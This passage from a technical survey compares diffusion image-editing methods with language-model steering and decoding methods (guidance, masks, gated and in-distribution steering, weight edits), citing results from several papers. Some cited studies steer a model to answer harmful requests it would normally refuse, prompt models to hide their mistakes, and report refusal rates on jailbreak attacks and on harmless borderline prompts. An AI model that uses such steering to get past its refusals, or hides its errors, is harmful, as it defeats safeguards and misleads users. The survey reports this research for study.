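The main experiments used low values of $\beta$, 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. At these settings, the method no longer recovers the original exactly, even with the old prompt. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and noise of 0.2 and 1.6. At $\beta = 1$, the totals are 2.2 and 2.6, so the method chooses the second token, as in the original text. At $\beta = 0.1$, the totals are 2.02 and 1.16, so it chooses the first token instead. The noise matters only when two tokens have nearly equal logits. McNichols and colleagues gave up exact recovery to get better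 edits, as Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues gave up realistic noise.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages, first to write like the students and then to prefer texts with the requested score over texts with other scores. They measured similarity as 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance in characters to the length of the longer text. A separate model graded the rewrites. Agreement between its scores and the requested scores is 1 if perfect and about 0 if no better than chance.

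| Version of Llama | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: agreement with requested score | Essays: similarity | Essays: agreement with requested score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Both training stages, no replay | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Both training stages, with replay | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |
| First training stage only, with replay | 0.795 | −0.026 | 0.733 | −0.005 |

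On summaries, replay makes the rewrite slightly more similar to the original and barely reduces agreement with the requested score. On essays, which are several times longer, replay more than doubles similarity but reduces agreement by a third. After only the first training stage, replay preserves most of the text, but the edit fails completely.

The first stage has this effect because the inferred noise depends on how well the model predicts the text. An untrained model predicts polished writing and assigns very low probability to a student's mistakes, so most of the noise only compensates for the poor prediction. McNichols and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it would apply to any text that a person wrote. A person writing a customer-service reply doesn't sample Gumbel noise, so the recovered noise describes only how the model could have produced the reply.

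Replay also preserves much more when the prompt contains the student's text, as it did in all these runs. In a separate test with untrained Llama and $\beta = 1$, replay gave a similarity of 0.61 with the text in the prompt and 0.33 without it. Including the text but not replaying the noise gave 0.31. The two together therefore preserved far more than either did alone, likely because a model that has the text in its prompt can return to the student's wording after inserting a word.

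Four teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, with one summary in each pair from Gumbel Machine and the other from a plain prompt. Leaving out ties, they found the Gumbel Machine version more similar to the student's summary in 62% of cases. Its similarity rating averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.67 for the plain prompt. The gain in similarity was small, and the teachers found the two versions about equally useful overall.

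A stronger model can get similar results from a prompt alone. When instructed to identify the words responsible for the score and replace only those, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a similarity of 0.477 and an agreement of 0.405 on the essays, almost the same as Gumbel Machine on Llama. On the summaries, it preserved more of the text (0.554) but matched the requested score less often (0.434).

The similarity score counts characters, so a missing "not" would barely lower it. In one printed example, with a similarity of 0.75, the rewrite keeps the content of a summary about food chains intact, repeating it almost word for word and adding two sentences at the end. But the experiments didn't test whether the facts in the rewrites were correct, so they don't show how often replay preserves a number or a name.

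### Inverting a masked diffusion model

Masked diffusion language models can use the same idea, called discrete inversion. To invert a text, the software chooses an order in which to hide the text's tokens, then works through that order in reverse. At each step, the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and the software infers Gumbel noise that would make the model output the original token. Filling in the masks again with the same order, noise and prompt recovers the original exactly. To edit the text, the software keeps the order and noise but changes the prompt.

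The construction resembles edit-friendly inversion. In both, the software makes the damaged versions directly from the original and then solves for the noise that leads back through them. The order of masking can change the edit, although every order recovers the original exactly.

This could help with some of the problems of left-to-right replay. The text has a fixed number of positions, so changing a word doesn't move the noise for the refund amount out of place. A changed token also affects only the tokens that the model fills in later, and the user can choose the order. If the model restores "84" before any of the words that set the tone, a warmer opening can't change the amount.

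The new prompt could still change the amount. When few other words are visible, little in the text favors 84 over any other amount, so its probability is low. Under the rule for replay, the chance of losing 84 depends on the proportion by which the new prompt lowers that probability. A prompt for a warmer reply that halves it would lose the amount half the time, even if the amount has its own position and no other word has changed yet. The number of positions is also fixed, so the reply has no room for "gladly" unless another word is removed.

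## What does a higher guidance scale cost, in images and in text?

If an image editor ignores part of a new prompt, the user can raise the guidance scale. Past a moderate scale, though, the picture hardly matches the prompt any better, while its colors become too strong, the results vary less, and more of the original disappears. The same formula works on a language model's token probabilities, but the useful scales are lower, and guidance can make an almost impossible word the most likely one.

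### What guidance does to a picture

The full name of the technique is classifier-free guidance. The guidance formula from the discussion of inversion is equivalent to

$$\epsilon_w = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the noise estimate with the prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the one without it. A scale of 1 therefore adds nothing to the prompt's own effect, and higher scales go further in the same direction.

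A little guidance improves pictures a great deal. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the FID of DiT-XL/2, a generator trained on ImageNet, fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at a scale of 1.5. FID is the Fréchet distance between generated and real pictures, calculated, like KID, from Inception vectors, so lower is better.

Text-to-image models usually run at much higher scales. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, generated 10,000 pictures from captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at each of five scales:

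| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | CLIP match with caption (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.84 | 0.298 |
| 5 | 15.08 | 0.310 |
| 7.5 | 17.71 | 0.312 |
| 9 | 20.01 | 0.312 |
| 12.5 | 21.23 | 0.313 |

Going from 5 to 12.5 adds 0.003 to the match and about 6 to the FID.

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, explain where the garish colors come from. They first convert the noise estimates into estimates of the clean picture, $D_c$ with the prompt and $D_\varnothing$ without it. Guidance then produces $D_c + (w-1)\Delta$, where $\Delta = D_c - D_\varnothing$. If part of $\Delta$ points in the same direction as $D_c$, adding that part just multiplies the picture by

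$$1 + (w-1)\frac{\|\Delta_\parallel\|}{\|D_c\|}$$

If this parallel part is 5% as long as $D_c$, the factor is 1.15 at a scale of 4 and 1.7 at a scale of 15. When pixel values run from −1 to 1, multiplying them by a factor above 1 pushes them toward the extremes, like turning up the contrast.

The loss of variety has a different cause. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested guidance on an example where each sample was a single number and the denoisers were perfect, so any fault had to come from guidance itself. The data for the prompt formed two clusters, but at a scale of 6, nearly all the samples ended up in one of them. Guidance pushes each sample away from where it would go without the prompt, and at high noise levels this carried them far outside the region where the data lie. In real generators,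 they observed that guidance at high noise levels leads samples toward a handful of "template images" for each prompt.

In image editing, guidance also magnifies inversion errors. In one of Chung and colleagues' edits, plain guidance tended to lose the splashing water in the background, which the edit was not meant to change.

### Keeping the benefit with less damage

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use guidance only in a middle interval of noise levels and set $w = 1$ everywhere else. On 512×512 ImageNet images, this improved the best model's FID from 1.81 to 1.40. They used guidance in only 6 of the 32 steps, at noise levels equivalent to 0.16 to 0.62 on the straight-line mix. Two other models improved from 2.23 to 1.68 and from 3.04 to 2.40. Most of the gain came from greater variety in the images.

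The interval also made higher guidance scales usable, raising the best scale for the largest model from 1.2 to 2.0. But the best interval depends on the measure of realism. Optimizing for a different measure moved it up to about 0.38 to 0.83.

Sadat and colleagues instead change the update itself. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), removes most of the parallel part, limits the length of $\Delta$ and reduces the update's overlap with earlier ones. With a small ImageNet model at a scale of 4, FID fell from 10.42 to 6.49 and average color saturation from 0.46 to 0.33. With Stable Diffusion XL at a scale of 15, saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but FID improved only from 26.29 to 25.35.

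*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that the parallel part made up 50 to 60% of the update's length in autoguidance, a variant that uses a weaker model's prediction in place of the one made without the prompt. With projection, the scale could reach 2.5 to 3 before the colors became too strong, compared with about 2 without it.

CFG++ changes one term in the DDIM step. It still uses the guided estimate of the clean image, but adds back the noise the network predicted without the prompt. Its guidance strength, $\lambda$, normally stays between 0 and 1.

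Chung and colleagues show that plain guidance can do the same thing if its scale changes from step to step. With $r_t = b_t/a_t$, as in the formula for inversion, the matching scale is

$$w_t = \lambda\,\frac{r_t}{r_t - r_{t-1}}$$

For Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule and 50 steps, this starts at about $9\lambda$, rises to about $15\lambda$ in the middle and drops below $4\lambda$ in the last few steps. So CFG++ also concentrates guidance in the middle, although its derivation does not involve intervals.

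At matched strengths, CFG++ lowered the FIDs in the table by 0.1 to 1.1, and its images fit the captions as well or slightly better. It helped more with inversion. When Chung and colleagues reconstructed 5,000 photos, CFG++ was more accurate at every strength.

Such gains need careful checking, because many automatic scores reward high guidance scales. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), a picture of an astronaut on a horse scored higher on a model of human preferences as the scale rose from 5.5 to 20, even though the picture got worse. *Guidance Matters* therefore calculates how much plain guidance each new method contains and compares the method with plain guidance at that scale. CFG++ won 61% of comparisons with plain guidance at the default scale, and between 51% and 58% at the matching scale of about 9, depending on the set of prompts.

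APG won only about 40% of the comparisons, with or without matching. This is weak evidence of how well APG works, because most of these scores reward the strong colors that APG is designed to remove.

### The same formula on words

A language model can also make its prediction twice. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, apply the formula to the logarithm of each token's probability:

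$$\log P_w(z) = \log P(z \mid \text{no prompt}) + w\,\bigl(\log P(z \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(z \mid \text{no prompt})\bigr)$$

The software then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Without the logarithms, each token gets a weight of

$$\frac{P(z \mid \text{prompt})^{w}}{P(z \mid \text{no prompt})^{w-1}}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a warm reply, and the model has written "We will". With the prompt, "gladly" has a probability of 0.60 and "refund" 0.30. Without it, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.60. A third token, "soon", has a probability of 0.10 either way. At a scale of 3, "gladly" gets a weight of $0.60^3/0.30^2 = 2.4$, "refund" gets $0.30^3/0.60^2 = 0.075$ and "soon" stays at 0.1. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, "gladly" has a probability of 0.93 and "refund" 0.03.

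Now add "joyously", with a probability of 0.001 with the prompt and 0.00001 without it. Its weight is $0.001^3/0.00001^2 = 10$, more than all the others together. To make room for it, "soon" drops to 0.099 with the prompt:

| Token | With prompt | Without prompt | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 3 with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gladly | 60% | 30% | 78% | 19% | 93% |
| refund | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.6% | 3% |
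| soon | 9.9% | 10% | 6% | 0.8% | 4% |
| joyously | 0.1% | 0.001% | 6% | 80% | 0% |

A word that the model would produce once in a thousand times now appears four times out of five. The formula uses only the ratio between the two predictions, so a ratio of 100 between two tiny probabilities has the same effect as a ratio of 100 between two large ones. A model's estimates are also least reliable for tiny probabilities.

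The last column uses a plausibility threshold from contrastive decoding, a related method. A token is eligible only if its probability with the prompt is at least $\alpha$ times that of the most likely token. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.06, which excludes only "joyously".

Even with the threshold, guidance can make the model state the wrong refund amount. If both predictions give "84" the same probability and agree on the alternatives, guidance doesn't change that probability, which is an advantage over a steering vector that pushes at every token. But guidance amplifies everything the prompt changes, including its side effects. Suppose the warm prompt slightly distracts the model, so that "84" has a probability of 0.90 with the prompt and 0.96 without it, and "48" has the rest. At a scale of 3, the probability of "84" falls to 0.56. The threshold doesn't exclude "48", because its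 probability with the prompt, 0.10, is more than a tenth of 0.90.

Bayes' rule justifies the formula for a single token, because the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly that token points to the prompt. This justification doesn't extend to the whole text, because the software rescales the probabilities at every token. Suppose a reply starts with "We" or "Your", each with a 50% probability with or without the prompt. The prompt matters only after "Your", where it raises the probability of one of two possible next words from 50% to 90%. Reweighting whole texts at a scale of 3 would raise the probability of "Your" to 74%, but token-by-token guidance leaves it at 50% because the predictions for the first word are the same with and without the prompt.

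*Selftok* (2025), which describes a model that generates pictures token by token, therefore doesn't call this adjustment "classifier-free guidance" and says that the adjustment lacks the Bayesian derivation available for diffusion. But *Progress by Pieces* (2025) points out that, despite that derivation, guided diffusion generally doesn't draw pictures from the reweighted distribution either.

### Which scales helped language models

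Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on older models, including GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models. A scale of 1.5 mostly improved results across nine standard benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. But on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and all four LLaMA models lost accuracy there. A stronger focus on the prompt presumably helps more when the answer depends on the passage than when the model has to recall a fact that the prompt doesn't contain.

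Their programming test shows a loss of variety much like the one in images. CodeGen-350M, a small model for writing Python, had one or a hundred attempts at each of 164 problems:

| Guidance scale | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

A guidance scale of 1.1 slightly helps a user who wants one answer, but it already hurts a user who can try many. With guidance, the model never solved some problems that it had occasionally solved without it. In school math with step-by-step reasoning, low scales improved accuracy. At high scales, the model still gave answers in the right format, but more of them were wrong.

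The best scale was higher for changing tone. Sanchez and colleagues gave the assistant GPT4All system prompts, which are standing instructions for the whole conversation, such as one asking for a sad response. They replaced the prediction without a prompt with one made using the model's default system prompt, so guidance amplified only the difference between the two instructions. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged the guided reply better at following the system prompt 75% of the time at a scale of 3. They found it about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided reply, and relevance began to decline only at a scale of 4.

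This is the closest match to the refund reply, since both predictions include the customer's message and differ only in the instruction about tone, but the voters judged relevance rather than accuracy.

More recent models seem to benefit less consistently. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how well models obey rules in a system prompt, such as a list of banned words. They contrasted predictions with and without the system prompt and used a plausibility threshold of 0.1. Guidance helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of their tests but did little or nothing for a version they had trained further on pairs of good and bad responses. They suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanism for obeying the system prompt, so there may be less to gain once training has strengthened it. The threshold brought only modest gains, which suggests that takeovers like that of "joyously" were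 not the main problem at the guidance scales they used.

Guidance also requires two predictions per token, which adds a lot of computation. According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), guidance isn't widely used when language models generate text.

### A fixed bonus for chosen words

SWAI, the method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), avoids the second prediction. It uses counts of how often each token occurs in texts with the wanted property, such as politeness, and in texts without it. The difference in log-odds, divided by its standard error, gives each token a score. At each step, SWAI considers only the model's most likely tokens, picks the highest-scoring ones among them and adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to their logits.

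For reading level, the best setting was $\delta = 1.5$, which multiplies a token's odds by about 4.5. A token with a probability of 0.1% can therefore reach at most about 0.4%, compared with 80% in the guidance example. The drawback is that a token's score is the same in every context, like $M(z)$ in the simplified model of steering.

When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote texts for a given reading level, GPT-4o classified 84.5% of the results as the intended level, compared with 37.1% for prompting. Perplexity fell from 12.0 to 8.9. For politeness, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 77.2%, but perplexity also rose, from 18.6 to 25.9. An and colleagues used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so prompting was a weak baseline. Their main results also don't measure whether a rewritten text kept its facts. A bonus for common, simple words could easily favor "may" over "must", which would change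 the text's meaning.

### No middle interval for left-to-right text

Each noise level applies to the whole picture. At a middle level, the rough layout is in place but every part can still change, so the software can guide the whole picture for a few steps and then let the model finish unguided. A model that writes left to right has no such stage, because each step fixes one token permanently and the unwritten part has no rough version. Guiding only the middle steps would mean guiding only the middle of the text, which would leave the greeting and sign-off of a warm reply unguided.

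A model's uncertainty about the next token is a more sensible substitute. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this uncertainty by the entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, and uses guidance only where $H$ exceeds a threshold. The choice between "gladly", "refund" and "soon" has an entropy of about 0.9, while the choice between "84" at 0.90 and "48" at 0.10 has an entropy of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, guidance would therefore shift the tone and leave the amount alone. If the model were uncertain enough about the amount to exceed the threshold, guidance would apply there too.

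Instead of removing the prompt for the second prediction, Yang and colleagues add the words "OUTPUT ERROR" before the uncertain token and push away from the result. They tested this at a scale of 1.5 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with eight runs per model:

| Model | No guidance | Guidance at every token | Guidance above an entropy of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
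| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3% | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6% | 72.9% | 84.6% |

With so few problems, a difference of two or three points means little. But selective guidance beat uniform guidance on all five models, and uniform guidance lowered the largest model's score by almost seven points. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to guidance disturbing steps where the model was already confident. Disturbance may also explain part of the gains, since even a meaningless cue such as "apple" improved results over no guidance, though less than "OUTPUT ERROR" did.

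Masked diffusion language models have a noise level, the share of masked tokens, so the interval can be tested on them directly. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) ran LLaDA on 13 kinds of task, such as using given keywords or writing with a given sentiment, with 200 prompts each. They started with guidance at a strength equal to $w = 3$ and switched it off partway through. When they chose the switching point separately for each prompt, and kept guidance on where they found no safe point, success fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. For sentiment, it rose from 66.6% to 70.8%, and 55% of the tokens were still masked at the typical switching point. In a separate test on prompts with a safe switching point, switching guidance off also made the text more fluent, with perplexity falling from 123 to 85.

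Guidance late in the process is largely unnecessary in both images and masked text. Early guidance does the most harm in images but provides most of the benefit in LLaDA. The measures may explain part of this difference, because the harm in images is mainly a loss of variety, which a success rate doesn't measure. Zhou and colleagues also always started guidance at the first step, so their results don't show whether starting later would help. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose LLaDA's guidance scale at each step for a given task.

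Autoguidance needed a change before it worked on text. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) tried it on language models that remove noise from continuous vectors, using an earlier version of the same model as the weak one. Autoguidance worked only when the weak version came from so early in training that it still kept repeating the same phrases. With later versions, the output collapsed. The paper's explanation is that guidance helps by pushing the text away from repetition.

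CFG++ has no direct equivalent in left-to-right language models, because they never add noise back between steps. Copying only its range of guidance scales, from 0 to 1, would give the prompt less influence than it has without guidance.

A projection like the one in APG could conceivably be applied to log-probabilities, though it seems untested on text. Adding a positive multiple of the log-probabilities to themselves only sharpens the distribution. For example, doubling them turns 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%, without changing the order. This is the counterpart of stronger colors in an image. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance reduced average entropy from 5.4 to 4.7 and also reordered the top tokens, so removing the sharpening would still leave the useful reordering. However, adding the same number to every logit changes the vector's direction without changing any probability,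 so the result of the projection would depend on the logits' zero point.

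## Does it help to change only certain places or moments?

Lowering the strength of an edit weakens it everywhere. Image editing methods often limit the edit to one area of the picture or to some of the denoising steps instead, and a mask can guarantee that everything outside the area stays the same. Limiting steering to certain tokens, layers or parts of a language model also often improves the trade-off between changing behavior and keeping content. But it doesn't guarantee that everything else stays the same, because a change at one token spreads to the tokens after it.

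### Masks for pixels

Suppose the dog's owner only wants to add a red collar. The user paints over the dog's neck, and this painted area is the mask, $M$, which is 1 where the editor may change the picture and 0 elsewhere. After each denoising step, the software combines two pictures:

$$x_t \leftarrow M \odot x_t^{\text{edit}} + (1-M) \odot x_t^{\text{orig}}$$

$x_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original photo at the same noise level, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. At the last step no noise remains, so every pixel outside the mask matches the original. If the model works on a compressed picture, the software also has to paste those pixels back in from the original at the end. *Towards Efficient Diffusion-Based Image Editing with Instant Attention Masks* (2024) describes masks as the most effective way to edit accurately.

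*DiffEdit* (Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues, 2022) finds the mask automatically. It adds noise to the photo and has the network estimate that noise twice, once with the old caption and once with the new one. If the caption changes from "a bowl of fruits" to "a basket of fruits", the two estimates should differ most around the bowl, so that area becomes the mask. Guidance uses a similar difference, but multiplies it to strengthen an edit. Inside the mask, DiffEdit starts from noise recovered by inversion, which helps the basket keep some of the bowl's shape.

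An automatic mask can be too small, which leaves part of the bowl in place, or so large that the fruit could change as well. *InstructEdit* (2023) therefore gets its mask from a segmentation model, a network trained to outline objects. Even a perfect mask doesn't protect anything inside it, so it doesn't help when the edit covers the whole photo, such as turning it into a painting.

### Reusing the original's attention

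Prompt-to-Prompt can preserve a layout without a mask by copying attention maps from the original image's run. In an image generator, every place in the picture has a query vector, and every prompt word has a key and a value. Comparing queries with keys gives the attention map, which sets how much of each word's value each place receives. Shuai and colleagues explain that the values carry the meaning.

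Suppose one place takes 80% of its input from "dog" and 20% from "beach". If the user replaces "dog" with "cat" and the software keeps the old map, that place now takes 80% from "cat", so the cat appears roughly where the dog was. *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes two further uses. When the user adds a phrase, the software adds maps for the new words and keeps the others. It can also multiply one word's map by a factor to strengthen or weaken that word's effect.

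This preserves the basic structure but not the pixels, so the sand may still change. Attention can also cover the wrong parts of the image. If "red" has some influence on the sand, amplifying the word may redden the sand as well as the collar.

Copying too much causes the opposite problem, in which the edit ignores the new prompt. *MasaCtrl* (Cao, 2023) reuses the original picture's features from self-attention, which connects places in the picture with one another. Reusing them throughout the denoising process gave almost exact copies of the original. MasaCtrl therefore starts reusing them only after the first steps, so that the new prompt can set the layout and the original can supply the appearance.

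### Why the timing of an image edit matters

The early denoising steps mostly determine a picture's layout, because heavy noise hides everything except large patterns. The late steps add texture. An edit that starts in the late steps can change brushwork but is unlikely to move a dog's legs.

In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) looked for this order in the activations of a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Simple classifiers could partly predict a picture's final class from the activations while the generator was making it, even at high noise. When they added equally heavy noise to real photographs, the classifiers did little better than chance. This is probably because the generator adds no fresh noise, so its starting noise already determines the picture, whereas heavy noise hides what was in a photograph.

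A steering direction that Wang and colleagues found at low noise was also poorly aligned with those found at high noise. They therefore made a coarse correction to the pixels in the early steps and used a steering vector in the middle and late steps. With this combination, 96.6% of the pictures belonged to the requested class, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method that also needed no extra training. The methods differ in more than timing, so the gain doesn't all come from the schedule.

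### A gate for each token

Left-to-right language models have no early and late steps of this kind, but software can decide at every token whether to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to an existing steering method $T$. At each layer, the gate turns an activation $h$ into a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the steering to apply:

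$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}, \qquad h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

To reduce toxicity, they trained $\theta$ and $b$ on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones, using the average activation of each sentence. The gate is close to 1 for activations like those of the toxic sentences and close to 0 for activations like those of the neutral ones.

For each method, they then chose the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows the results for adding a difference of averages, with and without the gate:

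| Model | Toxicity: unsteered | Toxicity: no gate | Toxicity: gate | MMLU: unsteered | MMLU: no gate | MMLU: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The limits keep the damage similar, so the gate's benefit appears as lower toxicity. A smooth gate isn't always much better than a switch. CAST, which turns steering fully on or off, reduced toxicity to 11.1% on the largest model, with MMLU accuracy at 74.3%, but on Gemma it reduced toxicity only to 14.1%.

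Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Without the gate, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a sentence about programming. With the gate and twice the steering strength, it wrote about an old man who had many children. But the gate protected only unrelated text, just as a pixel mask protects only what is outside it. After "A monkey loves eating", where the gate opened, the model wrote "numbers" and continued with file names.

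They applied the same method to an image generator, aiming to blur only pictures of bananas. The gate mostly left other pictures unblurred, but within a picture it typically failed to isolate the banana and blurred a wider area. It had been trained on whole-picture averages, which contain no information about where the banana was.

A gate works well for toxicity because most text isn't toxic. The tone of the refund reply is harder to separate. The activation at "84" also reflects the curt sentence around it, so a gate trained to detect curtness could open there, even though that token should stay the same.

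### Choosing a strength for each activation

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, calculate a strength for every token and layer. They first collect activations from prompts where the model shows the wanted behavior. After reducing these to their main directions of variation, they measure distance from the average with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations and allows for correlations. The method then uses

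$$\alpha = \max\{\alpha : d(h + \alpha v) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the collected activations lie. If no strength brings the activation that close, the method picks the one that brings it closest. It steers only at layers where the vector itself separates the two behaviors well, with an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, above 0.7.

Suppose each activation is a single number, the wanted activations have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the steering vector is 2. The upper limit is then 6.96. An activation of 1 gets a strength of 2.98, and an activation of 6 gets 0.48, so both end up at 6.96. The method therefore pushes every activation to the upper edge of the normal range, including activations that already show the behavior.

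Vogels and colleagues tested six models on three open-ended writing tasks involving refusals, hallucinations and a preference for immediate rewards. In their refusal example, steering was meant to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. A score of 1 means that steering corrected every answer that lacked the intended behavior. Averaged over the models and tasks, their method scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed strength of 1, though its perplexity was slightly higher (4.7 versus 4.3). The fixed strength could match their method on one task and do poorly on another. On the refusal task with Llama 1B, raising the fixed strength from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.05.

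MERA, a competing method that steers only when a classifier triggers it, averaged just 0.18, with a perplexity of 7.7. In one example it repeated "Here" instead of answering. So steering selectively doesn't prevent collapse if the steering is too strong.

Staying within the normal range doesn't protect correct answers either. When Vogels and colleagues steered six models toward correct answers on MMLU, four improved a little, but Qwen 2.5 7B lost 49% of its original accuracy. Steering that model at a fixed strength of 1 improved its accuracy slightly. An activation can look typical of correct answers and still lead to a wrong one. The distance check also covers only the main directions, which account for about 40% of the variation, so it can miss abnormal activations.

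### Where to draw the boundary

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, leave a token alone if it is already on the right side of a boundary. Their models had system prompts that told them to hide their own mistakes or to dismiss people in distress, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. A classifier trained on responses of both kinds provides a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$. The position of an activation along this direction is $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$. If $\rho$ is below $m$, one method moves the activation to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

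$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an activation 3 units below the boundary moves to 3 units above it, and one 0.1 units below moves to 0.1 above. For honesty they used $\alpha = 4$, which moves the first to 21 units above and the second to 0.7. The fixed target was even more extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the honest average, though they calculated the average and standard deviation from response averages, which vary less than single tokens. Vogels and colleagues would count such activations as far outside the normal range.

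A language model rated honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Same vector at every token | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Fixed target, below boundary only | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Reflection, below boundary only | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

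Reflection preserves the most knowledge but restores the least honesty and compassion, so part of its advantage comes from steering less. It did reduce repetition in long conversations. In the compassion test, the share of repeated four-token runs within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns with constant steering, but stayed stable with reflection.

When the goal was honesty, the fixed target damaged knowledge more than constant steering did. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's boundary, which places many activations from ordinary exam questions on the dishonest side. The classifier was trained on honest confessions and evasions, but not on neutral text. Reflection is less affected by this error because it barely moves activations just below the boundary.

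The toxicity gate avoids much of this problem by training on neutral sentences, where it should stay closed. For the refund reply, the neutral set would need to include amounts, dates and conditions in many tones, so that the gate learns to stay closed for them too.

### Changing selected parts of the network

Steering can also be limited to certain parts of the network. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately. Each head and neuron adds a vector to the activation. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a steering vector to find the heads and neurons that matter most for a behavior, then permanently changes their weights.

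For each part $i$, they calculate $g_i$, the cosine similarity between its average output and the steering vector. The size of the change is

$$\lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \tau,\, 0)}{\kappa}$$

If $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.15, a part with a similarity of 0.45 gets a change of 2, one with −0.30 gets −1, and one with 0.10 stays as it is. The new weights are

$$W_i' = W_i + \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^\top, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top \hat v}{\|W_i^\top \hat v\|}$$

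The edit multiplies the part's output along $\hat v$ by $1 + \lambda_i/\|W_i^\top\hat v\|$ and leaves its output in every other direction unchanged. If a head writes nothing along $\hat v$ for a given input, the edit adds nothing there, whereas plain steering would still add the full vector to that activation.

Sun and colleagues tested whether this made chat models refuse harmful requests disguised by two kinds of attack. On Llama-2-7B, refusals rose from 50% to 88%, but the average score on three tests of mathematics, programming and common sense fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. On Llama-2-70B, refusals rose from 67% to 97%, while the average score fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Constant steering at a strength of 1.5 on the same model raised refusals to only 79% and lowered the score almost as much, to 37.9%. The edit therefore offers a better trade-off at high refusal rates, but it still loses many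 correct answers. On a vision-language model from the Qwen family, refusals rose from 74% to 98% and the average score fell by less than one point.

The edit also made the 7B model refuse fewer harmless requests than constant steering did for the same gain in safety. The edit raised the model's refusal rate on harmless but deliberately borderline prompts from 60% to 66%. At a steering strength that produced a similar rate, the model refused only 61% of attacks.

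Different behaviors seem to depend on different parts of a model. For safety and truthfulness, the changes were concentrated in a few attention heads, but shortening a model's reasoning required changing neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues didn't test tone. If warmth depends on parts that also help the model state facts, carefully choosing which parts to change will do less to protect those facts.

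### Scheduling the steps of a diffusion language model

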